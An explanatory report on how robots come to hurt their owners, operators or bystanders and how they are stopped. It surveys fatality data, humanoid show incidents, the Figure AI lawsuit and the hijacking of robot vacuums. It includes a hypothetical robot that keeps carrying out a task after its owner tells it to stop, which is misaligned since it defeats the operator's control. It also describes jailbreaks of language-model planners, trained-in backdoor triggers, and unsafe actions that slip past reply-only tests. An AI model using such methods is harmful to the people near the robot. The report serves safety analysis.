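# Robots that harm their owners or operators, and how they are stopped

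## How a robot is commanded, how it can turn on its owner, and how it is stopped

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do and moves by its own motors. American factories have used robots since the early 1960s, mostly arms that work inside cages. Later robots move among people. They include vacuum cleaners, four-legged and humanoid robots, police robots and automatic weapons. Some of them have hurt the people who own, build or command them. The methods of stopping robots differ widely in what they can do.

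A robot's owner is the person or organization it belongs to. The operator is whoever is commanding it at the time, and a bystander is anyone else within its reach. At home, the owner and the operator are usually the same person. A police robot belongs to a department and takes its commands from an officer.

### One order, layer by layer

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot such as a household humanoid into a perception layer, a decision layer and a layer that plans and controls movement, all working in a physical space that people share. If the owner says "bring me the knife", the order passes through the layers in that sequence.

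The microphone records the sentence, and speech recognition turns it into text. Another program, often a large neural network, identifies a counter, a knife and a person in the camera images. Sensors in the joints measure the limbs' positions.

The text and the description of the scene then go to the planner. In many recent robots this is a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which engineers supply a library of skills, such as moving to a place or grabbing an object, and the model translates the text into a series of calls to those skills. Here the robot might be told to go to the counter, grasp the knife, go to the speaker and hold out the knife. The robot has not moved yet, and a person or another program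 could read the plan as text.

The movement controller turns each step into motion. It computes a path for the arm, then sends the motors a stream of commands, adjusting them as the robot sways or the grip slips. Its calculations use angles, speeds and forces, and usually no longer include the word "knife".

A newer design, the vision-language-action model, merges the planner with the controller. It is a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, describes a popular way to build one. The institute is a new nonprofit that is raising money for research in this area. Developers start with a model that already connects pictures with words, reassign the least-used items in its vocabulary to stand for movements, and train it on recordings of people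 steering a robot by hand. The model can act on an instruction without first writing out a plan, so an inspector may have no written plan to check.

A well-built robot also has a safety controller outside this chain. This is a separate, simple and tested computer or circuit that can stop the motors whatever the main software does. It receives only a few simple signals, such as the state of a stop button, the speed of a joint or the distance to the nearest person, and never receives the owner's instructions.

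Finally, the robot has network links to an app on the owner's phone and to the maker's cloud, the servers that send out software updates and may do part of the robot's computing. An order typed into the app goes to the planner, while a steering command from the same app can go straight to the movement controller. The Physical AI Safety Institute says makers have strong incentives to put the computing on the robot itself, because connections lag and drop out. It considers onboard computing a security problem. Whoever has the robot can get at the model inside it, whereas a chatbot company keeps its model on its own servers, where users can only send requests.

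The knife in the example can cut someone even though nobody has asked for anything wrong. Kim and colleagues use almost the same case to show why one safety mechanism is not enough. A filter that enforces distances and forces cannot detect that handing over a knife is dangerous, while a language model might identify the danger but cannot enforce anything in the fraction of a second before a collision. They therefore propose two guardrails. A guardrail is a check outside the model that inspects a planned action and blocks it if it breaks a safety rule. The first would screen the robot's plan and send unsafe plans back for revision, and the second would keep every motor command within physical limits.

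Ma and colleagues give a reason to want the second gate even where the first works well: the same action can be harmless in one physical state and dangerous in another. A robot can hold out a knife to a seated adult safely, but the same movement is dangerous if a child has run up since the first check approved the plan. The two gates are a proposal in a position paper, so the argument for them is stronger than the evidence that they work.

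### Where the harm gets in

"Turning on its owner" loosely describes events that have little in common inside the machine. A robot can come to harm the people around it in five ways, and in one further case nothing inside the robot has gone wrong.

**Malfunction or operator error** can enter at any layer. A camera misjudges where a handle is, a joint sensor drifts, a programmer leaves a mistake in the controller, or an operator presses the wrong button or walks up to a machine that still has power. Ma and colleagues argue that small errors grow as they pass from perception to decision to action, partly because the layers rarely pass on how uncertain their outputs are. On this account, a robot with many layers can injure someone without any one component failing badly. For example, the planner receives a knife's position with no warning that it is a guess, and the arm moves there at full speed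 instead of slowing down to look again.

**A hijack** occurs when someone gains control of a robot without authorisation, typically through its network links. The intruder's commands then travel the same path as the owner's, and the planner, controller and motors may all work as their engineers intended. The robot lacks a check on who is giving the order. Depending on how far the link reaches, the intruder gains control of at least the camera and microphone, in worse cases the motors, and in the worst cases the software itself.

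**A harmful instruction that the robot accepts** enters at the planner, the same way ordinary orders do. The speaker may be the rightful operator or a bystander within range of the microphone. A jailbreak is wording that makes a language model carry out a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Ma and colleagues point out that it works at the time of use, by exploiting how the model interprets its input, and leaves the model itself unchanged. If the planner also takes in camera images, a misleading input can come from the scene instead of from speech. In one variant in the survey by Ma and colleagues, which has no counterpart in a chatbot, the model gives a safe verbal reply but produces an unsafe action, so a test that checks only the reply would pass the robot.

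**A model corrupted in training** can make a robot dangerous before its owner first uses it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, trained into a model, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. It can be in the planner or in the vision-language-action model, and it gets there through tampered training data or a tampered model that the maker builds on. The robot could fetch the knife correctly every day for a year, then do something else when the trigger comes into view. Ordinary testing is weak at finding backdoors because a tester who does not know the trigger sees a robot that behaves normally.

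The Physical AI Safety Institute groups hacking, jailbreaks and altered models together as goals that a malicious actor instils. They are better treated separately because they need different defences. An owner needs a secure connection to keep out a hijacker, but that connection does not stop a spoken jailbreak. Neither a secure connection nor a well-behaved user removes a backdoor in an altered model.

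**A system pursuing its task against its operator's wish** is the route familiar from films, and it too enters at the planner. For example, an owner asks a robot to bring her a knife, then changes her mind and tells it to put the knife down. The robot carries on because its training rewarded finishing the task, so it treats the new instruction as an obstacle. Only this route involves anything like an aim of the machine's own, and that aim may be no more than an objective left over from training that no longer matches what the operator wants. In the other four routes, either a person supplies the harmful purpose or there is none. The Physical AI Safety Institute treats misaligned goals in robots mainly as a future risk, which it expects to become dangerous with capable general-purpose robots. It concedes that an AI system trying to cause harm today would find it easier to persuade a human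 to act than to control a robot's hands.

The last route to harm is **the commander**. The robot hears, plans and moves correctly and obeys the person entitled to command it, but that person is a threat to a bystander, a household, or the citizens or soldiers under his authority. No layer has a fault to repair, and making the robot more obedient, which helps against several of the other routes, makes this one worse. The Physical AI Safety Institute classes this as concentration of power and notes that whoever controls many capable robots could be very hard to remove. It considers governance research critical here, whereas it finds accidents, hacking and misalignment especially open to technical solutions.

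### Four ways to stop a robot

"Kill switch" is the everyday name for any means of shutting a machine down. The term leaves out the most important detail, which is the layer the switch acts on.

An *emergency stop* is a control that a person works by hand to halt a machine's dangerous motion, overriding its other functions. The usual form is the big red button on a factory machine. Its signal bypasses the planner and goes to the safety controller or straight to the circuit that feeds the motors. A shouted "stop" is not an emergency stop, because it passes through the microphone and the planner like any other order, and a fault in either can keep it from halting the robot. A button that only sends a message to the main software is not one either, because the same kind of fault can block the message.

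A *protective stop* is one that the machine's own safety system triggers, for example when a person comes too close. It acts on the motors through the safety controller. Because nobody has to activate it, it is the only one of the four that can help a person who has not noticed the danger. It depends on its sensors, and a scanner that detects a whole body walking in may miss a finger. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injury reports filed with the US workplace safety regulator, concludes that workers need collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities.

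A *remote disable* is a command sent over a network to stop or lock a robot. It arrives by the same links a hijacker uses and normally acts on the robot's main software, so it fails when the connection fails and can fail when an intruder has changed that software. Its advantage is that someone in another city can use it on many robots at once, though this becomes a disadvantage if the wrong person controls it.

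A *physical override* is a way to stop or move a robot by acting directly on its motors and joints, without going through its main software. Examples include a brake, a mechanical release and a power cut-off, such as an emergency stop wired into the power supply. Stopping the robot is sometimes the wrong thing to do. If an arm stops while pinning someone against a wall, the person is still trapped, and rescuers need a way to move the arm.

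The goal of stopping any robot is to reach a safe state, in which the stopped machine can no longer hurt anyone. For a fixed arm, this usually means cutting the power and making sure nothing is caught in the arm. A humanoid is harder to stop safely because it falls over when it loses power.

Fewer of these routes can defeat a stop that acts at a lower level of the machine. A hard-wired emergency stop works against a jailbreak or a backdoor just as it does against a programming mistake, because the circuit works the same way whatever the reason the motors are turning. The drawback is that somebody has to reach it. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee who reached underneath an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch; the wheel moved and ran over his hand. All four stops are doubtful against the robot's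 commander, who has the remote disable and probably the handheld stop. The people the robot is approaching have, at best, a button on its body.

### How many deaths, and how many robots

The best count of deaths comes from American workplaces. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the descriptions in the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years, 34 involving stationary robots and seven involving mobile ones. In 32 cases the description recorded the robot striking or touching the worker while moving under its own power, and in 24 somebody was doing maintenance at the time, typically clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

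In the first known American death, in 1979, a robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker at a car plant. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for another 30 minutes. In the first case that the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated, in 1984, a worker had entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting off or locking out the power. In each of several later investigations that Layne reviews, a person was in contact with a machine that was still energized. For traditional industrial robots, he recommends guarded cells, complete power shutdown, and a lock that keeps the power off while someone is inside.

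These cases all belong to the first route, malfunction or operator error. Better collision detection would have saved some of these workers, but a locked power switch would have saved more, if the investigated cases are typical. This differs a little from the Physical AI Safety Institute's summary that the main danger from robots has been the failure of collision detection.

The count of 41 deaths is uncertain. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reported an earlier count by the same institute of 61 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2015, about 50% more over a shorter period. The most likely explanation is that the two counts defined "robot" differently, since, as Layne says, the word has no unambiguous definition. Deaths were rare by either count. In Layne's data they also stayed level, at seven to nine in each span of five or six years, while annual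 installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000.

Injuries are far more common and mostly minor. Suresh and colleagues found 1,076 robot-related claims at Ohio's state insurer between 2001 and 2020, of which 85% involved only medical costs or at most a week off work. About a fifth were strains and similar injuries that didn't involve being hit by a machine, such as those from lifting robot parts. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the period, and serious claims, those with eight or more days lost, fell by 61%. They also cite 77 robot-related incidents with severe injuries nationwide between 2015 and 2022.

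We can learn little about humanoids from this evidence, because Layne's data end in 2017, Ohio's end in 2020, and humanoids have sold in quantity only since 2025. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide that year, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Its rival Counterpoint estimated that 16,000 were installed (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), and IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000. News reports also differ on Omdia's figure for the Chinese maker Unitree, which is 4,200 in TechNode and over 5,000 in Fortune (2026).

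Estimates for 2026 differ more widely. For the first half of the year, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives 19,100 from the firm Smart Analytics Global, and Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed over 40,000 for China alone, according to Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. The counts differ partly, again, because definitions do. Unitree complains that its competitor AgiBot counts machines on wheels, which Unitree does not accept as humanoids, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports later Counterpoint figures of over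 16,000 for the third quarter and over 38,000 for the first nine months. All the counts show shipments growing several-fold a year, though they are still small compared with the 400,000 industrial robots installed in 2017.

Where these robots are used matters as much as how many there are. In the first half of 2026, 33.6% of humanoids went to entertainment and performance, 19% to guiding people in public places, and 12.8% to factories, according to Counterpoint figures reported by El Diario Web. Vedomosti reports that AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in one Chinese amusement park chain by the end of the year. The fenced cell and locked power switch that Layne recommends do not suit a robot that has to dance for a crowd or shake hands with people.

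Most safety research on humanoid robots deals with physical safety. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most were about avoiding collisions, making limbs yield on contact, and coping with broken hardware and falls. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards, or social and ethical questions. This focus is sensible given the record of deaths at work, which nearly always involved a moving part and a person in its way, but it means that hijacks and much of what can go wrong inside an AI planner have been studied less. Funding for the general-purpose models that now drive robots is also uneven. By the Physical AI Safety Institute's estimate, companies have raised over $18.7 billion to build these models, while dedicated funding for their safety "rounds to zero". The institute seeks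 donations, so it has reason to emphasise the gap, and its estimate leaves out whatever the companies spend on safety from their own budgets.

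## Humanoid robots that struck bystanders at public shows

Many humanoids are used for entertainment, so many people first see one dancing or performing martial arts. Three accidents at such shows, all involving Unitree robots, became widely known through video. One robot was an H1, which is 180 cm tall and weighs 47 kg. The other two were confirmed or probable G1s, a smaller model that weighs 35 kg and sells for about $13,500. Only one of the three robots is known to have hit a bystander.

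### Three events on video

On 9 February 2025, several H1 robots took part in a Lunar New Year gala in Tianjin. In footage described in Oddity Central's *Humanoid Robot Appears to Attack Crowd at Popular Chinese Festival*, a spectator held out a hand to one of the robots, which moved its arms erratically and rushed towards the crowd until security guards and an apparent supervisor pulled it back. Asia Business Daily's *When Reaching Out to the Robot, It Suddenly Snaps Its Head Forward*, citing Reuters, adds that the robot thrust its head at the spectator. OODA Loop's *Tianjin Robot Incident Raises Alarm Over Public Safety and Robotics* gives the date as 6 February and reports no injuries.

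The organisers called it a "simple robot failure" and said the robot had passed earlier safety tests, according to Daily Mail's *Chilling moment humanoid robot 'attacks' crowd at Chinese festival* (2025), but that explanation doesn't identify which part failed. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that keeps a register of AI incidents, blames "a programming or sensor error" in OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee*, but an AI system wrote that summary and it gives no evidence for the diagnosis. Another possibility is that the robot stumbled. A walking robot that starts to tip over takes quick steps in the direction of the fall and may throw out its arms, which can look like a lunge, but nobody has shown that this happened in Tianjin.

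A video that circulated in February 2026 showed a G1 losing its balance in front of a crowd in China. A man who appears to have been its operator tried to grab it to keep it from tipping over. As the robot hit the ground, it thrashed its limbs and struck him in the nose, Futurism reported, and he bled heavily.

The usual explanation of this accident comes from Eren Chen, who posted the footage and says he works for another robotics firm, Booster Robotics. He wrote that the G1 "is trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". In reinforcement learning, the method he refers to, a program tries many movements and keeps those that earn a reward. If developers reward only getting up, the program does not learn to avoid a person standing nearby. Chen's explanation is plausible, but he may have a commercial interest in finding fault with Unitree, and he gave no evidence from the robot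 itself.

The Xinjiang case is the one in which a robot hit a bystander. On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a humanoid in a clown wig was giving a martial arts display at the botanical garden in Urumqi when it turned, kicked and hit a boy in the abdomen. The robot was probably a G1, and there were no clear barriers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, which also includes the mother's statement that her son was not seriously harmed. She also complained that the staff reacted slowly, according to a Shanghai Daily report quoted by NDTV. According to Newsbeast's *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ κλώτσησε παιδί στο στομάχι κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης πολεμικών τεχνών*, the robot staggered backwards after the kick, recovered its balance and continued the show.

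Accounts differ on who or what controlled the kick. The AI Incident Database lists remote-operation systems among those allegedly involved but leaves the cause open. Da Costa's *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China* describes a scripted routine that the child came too close to. Both could be right, because an operator can start a stored routine by remote control and then have little influence over where the foot goes.

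### Other injuries

The worst injury in this group happened on 12 November 2025, before the Xinjiang kick, but the press did not report it until August 2026. A kindergarten class was visiting the science museum in Xiangyang, in central China. 聯合新聞網's *看機器人表演竟被一腳踢掉4顆牙* describes surveillance video of children standing around a robot controlled by a staff member. The robot moves forward, lifts a leg, spins and kicks a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* reports that the museum said the operator "did not properly judge the safe distance" and described the session as training rather than a scheduled show.

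The girl's family asked for 150,000 yuan, and the company that operated the robot offered 20,000 yuan on top of medical costs. Later in August the company confirmed a settlement but kept the terms private, according to 三立新聞網's *5歲女童遭機器人「爆頭迴旋踢」！噴血慘斷4顆牙* (2026). The company also confirmed to the magazine China News Weekly (中国新闻周刊) that the robot was a Unitree product. The magazine's report, *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), adds that the family repeatedly requested the operator's qualifications and training records and received none.

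An elderly spectator fell and was bruised in a collision with a humanoid robot at a shopping mall in Chengdu in February 2026. The magazine writes that the robot left its planned path and knocked the person down. A witness cited in Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* said instead that the spectator ran into the robot while trying to get out of its way.

On 21 March, a Unitree robot in Shaanxi province approached its audience swinging its arms and hit a boy in the face as it spun, according to Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo*. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) adds that the robot failed to detect the child and continued its routine. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes a very similar incident in which a G1 hit one child and grazed another. Infobae gives no date, so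 this may be the same accident.

In Medellín on 8 October 2026, a humanoid robot's arm hit the Colombian streamer Westcol on the back of the head while he was showing the robot to his online audience, and he fell. The broadcast resumed after a short pause. The robot then broke a glass display case, toppled over and lay twitching, according to the Russian news item *Человекоподобный робот за $100 000 ударил человека, разбил стекло* (2026). The item calls the robot a G1 but prices it at over $100,000, so either the model or the price is probably wrong. It tentatively attributes the accident to the robot doing dance moves and judging the nearby space too poorly to avoid people and furniture.

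### Whether the robots attacked anyone

Headlines about these events often use the word "attack". An attack is aimed at somebody, so the word fits only if the robot detected a person and directed the blow at them, or if an operator did so through the robot.

Most of these robots do not appear to have targeted the people they hit. The Urumqi robot was giving a martial arts display and would presumably have made the same roundhouse kick with nobody in front of it. The Shaanxi robot seems not to have detected the boy. The fallen G1 was flinging its limbs in every direction, so it probably wasn't aiming at the nose it hit. In December 2025, another G1 kicked an engineer while copying a man's movements (OECD, *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test*, 2025). A robot that copies a kick will hit anyone in the way, including the person it is copying.

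The Tianjin case is less clear, since the robot moved towards a particular part of the crowd just after someone there reached out to it. The hardest case to dismiss happened in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia. According to Infobae, a customer tried to shake hands with a robot, got no response and shoved its shoulder. Seconds later the robot took up a fighting stance and advanced on him, kicking and slapping, until two employees held it. Some viewers thought the scene was staged. An employee could also have started a stored fighting routine, or the shove could have triggered one. The video alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, and none of them requires the robot to have taken offence.

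Infobae attributes such episodes to technical or programming faults, not to a decision by the robot to hit anyone. It is probably right about the robot, but it leaves out the operator, whom the Xiangyang museum blamed directly. Security researchers have taken control of Unitree humanoids without authorisation, but none of these accounts mentions a hijack. The evidence consists of videos and of statements by organisers, relatives and onlookers, several of whom have an interest in how the incidents are explained. On that evidence, malfunction or operator error best explains nearly all the cases, so it is inaccurate to call them attacks.

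Reports sometimes overstate the contact. In March 2026 a woman in her seventies went to hospital after a widely shared "altercation" with a humanoid in Macau. SOL's *Robô humanoide atinge menina no rosto na China* (2026) reports that police told the news agency Lusa the robot had never touched her. She had been frightened and felt unwell.

### Robots that staff could not quickly switch off

In early 2026, a humanoid robot dancing in a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, began slapping a table and sent chopsticks and sauce flying. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* reports that one employee could not pull it away, and that it marched in place even with three people holding it until staff deactivated it. The robot appears to have been an X2 from the Chinese maker AgiBot, according to The American Bazaar.

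In a statement quoted in eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*, Haidilao said that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control". The company said it was performing programmed movements and that staff had brought it closer to a table than usual at a guest's request. But according to *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026), an employee told The Mercury News that somebody had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance. If the company is right that nothing malfunctioned, a robot in working order kept dancing against a table while three adults tried to hold it back. A movement controller corrects for disturbances, and unless it can detect people, it would correct for a waiter pulling on the robot's neck strap as it would for any other disturbance.

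TechCentral.ie's *The robot didn't go rogue* observes that one employee seemed to be trying to stop the robot with a phone. A phone app that stops a robot is a remote disable, which only the person with the phone can use. The robot may also have had an emergency stop, but the staff did not seem to know of one.

A handheld controller works only while the operator has hold of it. At a demonstration in China, a humanoid swung a leg at the engineer operating it, then kicked the remote control out of his hands. He got it back and regained control, and nobody reported an injury, according to Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns*. For those few seconds he could not command the robot, and if his only stop control was on the remote, he could not halt it either.

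### How hard a robot may hit a person

Some factories let robots work next to people without a fence, so engineers had to decide how much contact is acceptable. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first addressed this in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and has since moved its content into the standard ISO 10218-2:2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the ISO robotics committee, describes a mode called power and force limiting, in which the robot may touch a worker as long as the contact stays below set limits.

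The standard separates clamping from free impact. In clamping, which it calls quasi-static contact, the robot traps a hand or another part of the body against something and the person cannot move away. Witnesses cited by Infobae described this kind of contact at Tesla's factory in Austin, where a robot that moved aluminium parts pinned an engineer and dug its metal claws into his back and arm until a colleague pressed the emergency stop. In a free impact, or transient contact, the robot pushes a body part that can give way, as in the Urumqi kick.

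In a free impact, the force lasts only a fraction of a second and depends mostly on speed. Clamping can injure someone even at low speed, because the force is sustained and depends mainly on how hard the motors push. Weight also matters when a humanoid falls on someone. A 35 kg G1 lying on a child presses down with up to about 340 newtons (N), even with its motors off.

Each kind of contact can also cause harm through total force or through pressure, which is force divided by area. The standard limits both. Force limits matter for broad contact, such as a padded arm against a thigh, and pressure limits for edges and points. A force of 200 N spread over 20 square centimetres produces a pressure of 10 N per square centimetre. The same force on one square centimetre, about the size of a tooth, produces twenty times that pressure. These limits have to vary by body part, since a thigh can take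 a blow that would damage an eye.

A simple model estimates the peak force of a free impact. It treats the person's body as a spring between two masses and assumes that all the energy of their relative motion goes into compressing the spring:

F = v·√(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_human + 1/m_robot

F is the peak force, v is the speed at which limb and body meet, and k is the stiffness of the body part, or the force needed to compress it by a given distance. The reduced mass, μ, combines the masses of the robot and the person. The robot's mass here is the effective mass of the moving limb, which is less than that of the whole machine. The formula treats the body part as a spring and sets the energy of motion, ½μv², equal to the energy in the compressed spring, ½kx². The greatest compression is then x = v·√(μ/k), and multiplying it by k gives F = v·√(μk).

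Suppose a robot leg with an effective mass of 5 kg hits the abdomen of a 40 kg person, and the abdomen has a stiffness of 10 N per millimetre, or 10,000 N per metre. These are round numbers for illustration, not limits from the standard. The reduced mass is 1/(1/40 + 1/5), or about 4.4 kg, and the force is about 211 N for each metre per second of speed.

| Speed at contact | Peak force | Compression of the abdomen |
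|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 53 N | 0.5 cm |
| 1 m/s | 211 N | 2.1 cm |
| 5 m/s (a fast kick) | 1,054 N | 10.5 cm |

ISO 10218-2 requires industrial robot applications to have a reduced-speed function that keeps the robot at or below 0.25 m/s. The kick at 5 m/s is twenty times faster and produces twenty times the force, whatever mass and stiffness one assumes. By the same formula, a designer who wanted to keep this impact below 200 N would have to limit the leg's speed to 0.95 m/s.

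The same kick exerts almost as much force on a 20 kg child, 1,000 N instead of 1,054 N, because the mass of the leg dominates the calculation. The child's body is also smaller and more fragile, and the child's face is at the height of a robot's foot. ISO wrote the standard for industrial robots, which work around employees, and a force that a worker can tolerate may not be safe for a five-year-old.

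The model is least reliable for the hardest blows because it assumes the abdomen stays equally soft however far it is compressed. The 10.5 cm compression in the table is a large part of the depth of a child's torso, and real tissue would stiffen well before that, so the true peak force is probably higher. The model also leaves out the motors, which may keep driving the leg forward during contact, and anything that happens afterwards, such as the child's head hitting the floor. It is good enough to show that a fast kick is far outside the range of gentle contact, but it cannot predict a particular injury.

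### The Figure AI lawsuit

Applying even this simple formula to a real humanoid requires measuring its limbs' speed and effective mass, or the impact force itself. Makers are best placed to take these measurements. A lawsuit in California concerns what one maker allegedly did with such results.

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, an American company that builds general-purpose humanoids. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, claiming it had fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. According to the blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint alleges that the Figure 02 robot produced more than enough force in testing to fracture a human skull.

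Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash a quarter-inch (6 mm) deep into a steel refrigerator door. He had prepared a safety plan for a presentation to two prospective investors and had warned executives not to downgrade it. He says the company "gutted" the plan the same month it closed a large investment round, which he argues could have misled its backers. *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, by Thubron, reports these claims and Figure AI's response that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court.

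Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial. One of his claims is wrongful termination in violation of public policy. According to the law firm DDG, this doctrine protects employees dismissed for trying to uphold duties such as workplace safety. The status of the case is unclear, and no ruling or settlement is widely known.

The skull claim is physically plausible, since a skull is much stiffer than an abdomen and greater stiffness means a higher peak force. But this doesn't establish whether Figure's tests found what Gruendel describes, or why he lost his job. If the case reaches trial, the test results could also matter to people who buy or rent humanoids for shows, who seldom have any measurement of how hard the robots hit.

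### What distance, barriers and speed limits would have prevented

A solid barrier that kept spectators out of the robot's reach would very probably have protected the children in Urumqi, Xiangyang and Shaanxi. A line on the floor would have been weaker protection, because robots and children can both cross it. In Xiangyang and Shaanxi, the robot moved towards the children before it hit them. Mint mentions a sports day in Xinjiang where children ran onto the field to join a robot's martial arts display.

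Suppose a robot advances at 1 m/s while a child runs towards it at 2 m/s, and it takes 1.5 seconds for an operator to react and the robot to stop. The gap closes by 4.5 metres in that time, so an open floor needs roughly that much room plus the length of the robot's leg. If a barrier holds the child back, the gap closes by only 1.5 metres. In Tianjin, a barricade gave the guards time to catch the robot. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) describes robots that lost control and crashed into barriers before a robotics conference and games in Beijing in August 2026, and the damage it reports was to property. A barrier may also have to stop loose parts. In October, a Unitree H2-X lost part of a leg during a failed side flip in Hangzhou.

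None of this would have helped the man with the bleeding nose. An operator works inside the barrier, and cutting the robot's power would not have kept it upright. His safest course was to let the $13,500 robot fall. Stopping a humanoid does not always prevent a collision either. According to the OECD's summary of the Shaanxi case, experts want mandatory collision avoidance for robots in public. That would be useful for a robot walking through a mall, but one that stops in the middle of a kick is standing on one leg and may fall onto the person it has just detected.

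Speed limits can protect bystanders where barriers do not work. At 250 mm/s, the kick in the example would be a push of about 53 N. That speed is too slow for most martial arts moves, but it suits greetings and handshakes. An amusement park manager told 中国新闻周刊, under a pseudonym, that his park forbids large, fast movements while robots interact with children, and that staff move the crowd back before any big move. Every show has an operator and a separate safety attendant.

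He told the magazine that these precautions are voluntary. The industry has no uniform standard, operators do not know what would count as compliance, and anyone who can afford a robot can go into business with it. How quickly the emergency stop is pressed depends on the experience of the person on duty. His precautions require staff and a gap of several metres, and a restaurant aisle is too narrow for that gap. A robot there would have to move slowly all the time or stay away from the tables.

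## Home robots controlled by strangers

Barriers and low speeds protect an audience from a robot whose operator means no harm. Homes have no such barriers, and a stranger in another country may be steering the robot. In 2024, hijackers took over robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes. Since then, people testing their own machines have found ways to gain access to far more vacuums and to a heavy lawnmower with blades.

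### The Ecovacs takeovers of 2024

On 24 May 2024, a Minnesota lawyer named Daniel Swenson heard what sounded like scraps of a voice from his robot vacuum, a Deebot X2 made by the Chinese company Ecovacs. He saw in the Ecovacs app that someone outside his household was using the live camera and remote control, according to Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024). He thought this was a glitch and restarted the robot. PC Gamer reports that it turned back on and shouted racist obscenities even after he had changed his account password. It stopped when he switched it off, and he moved it to the garage.

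The same day, another Deebot X2 chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles while someone shouted abuse through its speaker. A third, in El Paso on 29 May, yelled obscenities until its owner unplugged it. These dates come from the AI Incident Database. *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024), from Australia's ABC News, made the cases widely known that October. The total number of hijacked robots is unclear, according to *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*, from Tom's Guide.

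The Verge's *Hackers took over robovacs to chase pets and yell slurs* (2024) reports that Ecovacs blamed "credential stuffing", in which intruders try passwords stolen from other websites, hoping that people have reused them. The company said it had found no evidence that the passwords came from a breach of its own systems, according to Deccan Herald.

That explanation doesn't account for why Swenson's robot went on shouting after the password change, which should have shut out an intruder who knew only the old password. Ecovacs' servers may have left the intruder logged in, or he may have had another way in. Researchers had already warned the company about a weak PIN system and a Bluetooth flaw. Bluetooth is an unlikely route, because it works only at short range and the intruders reached robots in Minnesota and California on the same day.

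### Thousands of DJI vacuums

In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums in other people's homes while trying to drive his own with a PlayStation controller. His was a Romo, the first robot vacuum from the Chinese drone maker DJI. Azdoufal leads AI strategy at a vacation rental company and isn't a security professional, but with the help of an AI coding assistant he worked out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers and wrote his own app. The app identified itself with his robot's token, a piece of data meant to prove that he owned that one device. DJI's servers instead treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

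Azdoufal demonstrated this to The Verge, which reported it in *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. In nine minutes, his laptop listed 6,700 DJI devices and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. He could reach over 10,000 devices if DJI's portable power stations, which use the same servers, were included. When a reporter gave him the serial number of a colleague's Romo in another country, he could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% battery, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the home.

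He did not steer that robot, or watch and listen through it, because DJI had already restricted those functions. He says he had tested remote control, the camera and the microphone earlier with a friend. During the demonstration he also opened his own robot's video without entering its PIN. His access to floor plans and status reports is therefore well established, but the main evidence that he could have driven thousands of vacuums is his own account. DJI admitted that strangers could in theory have watched live video.

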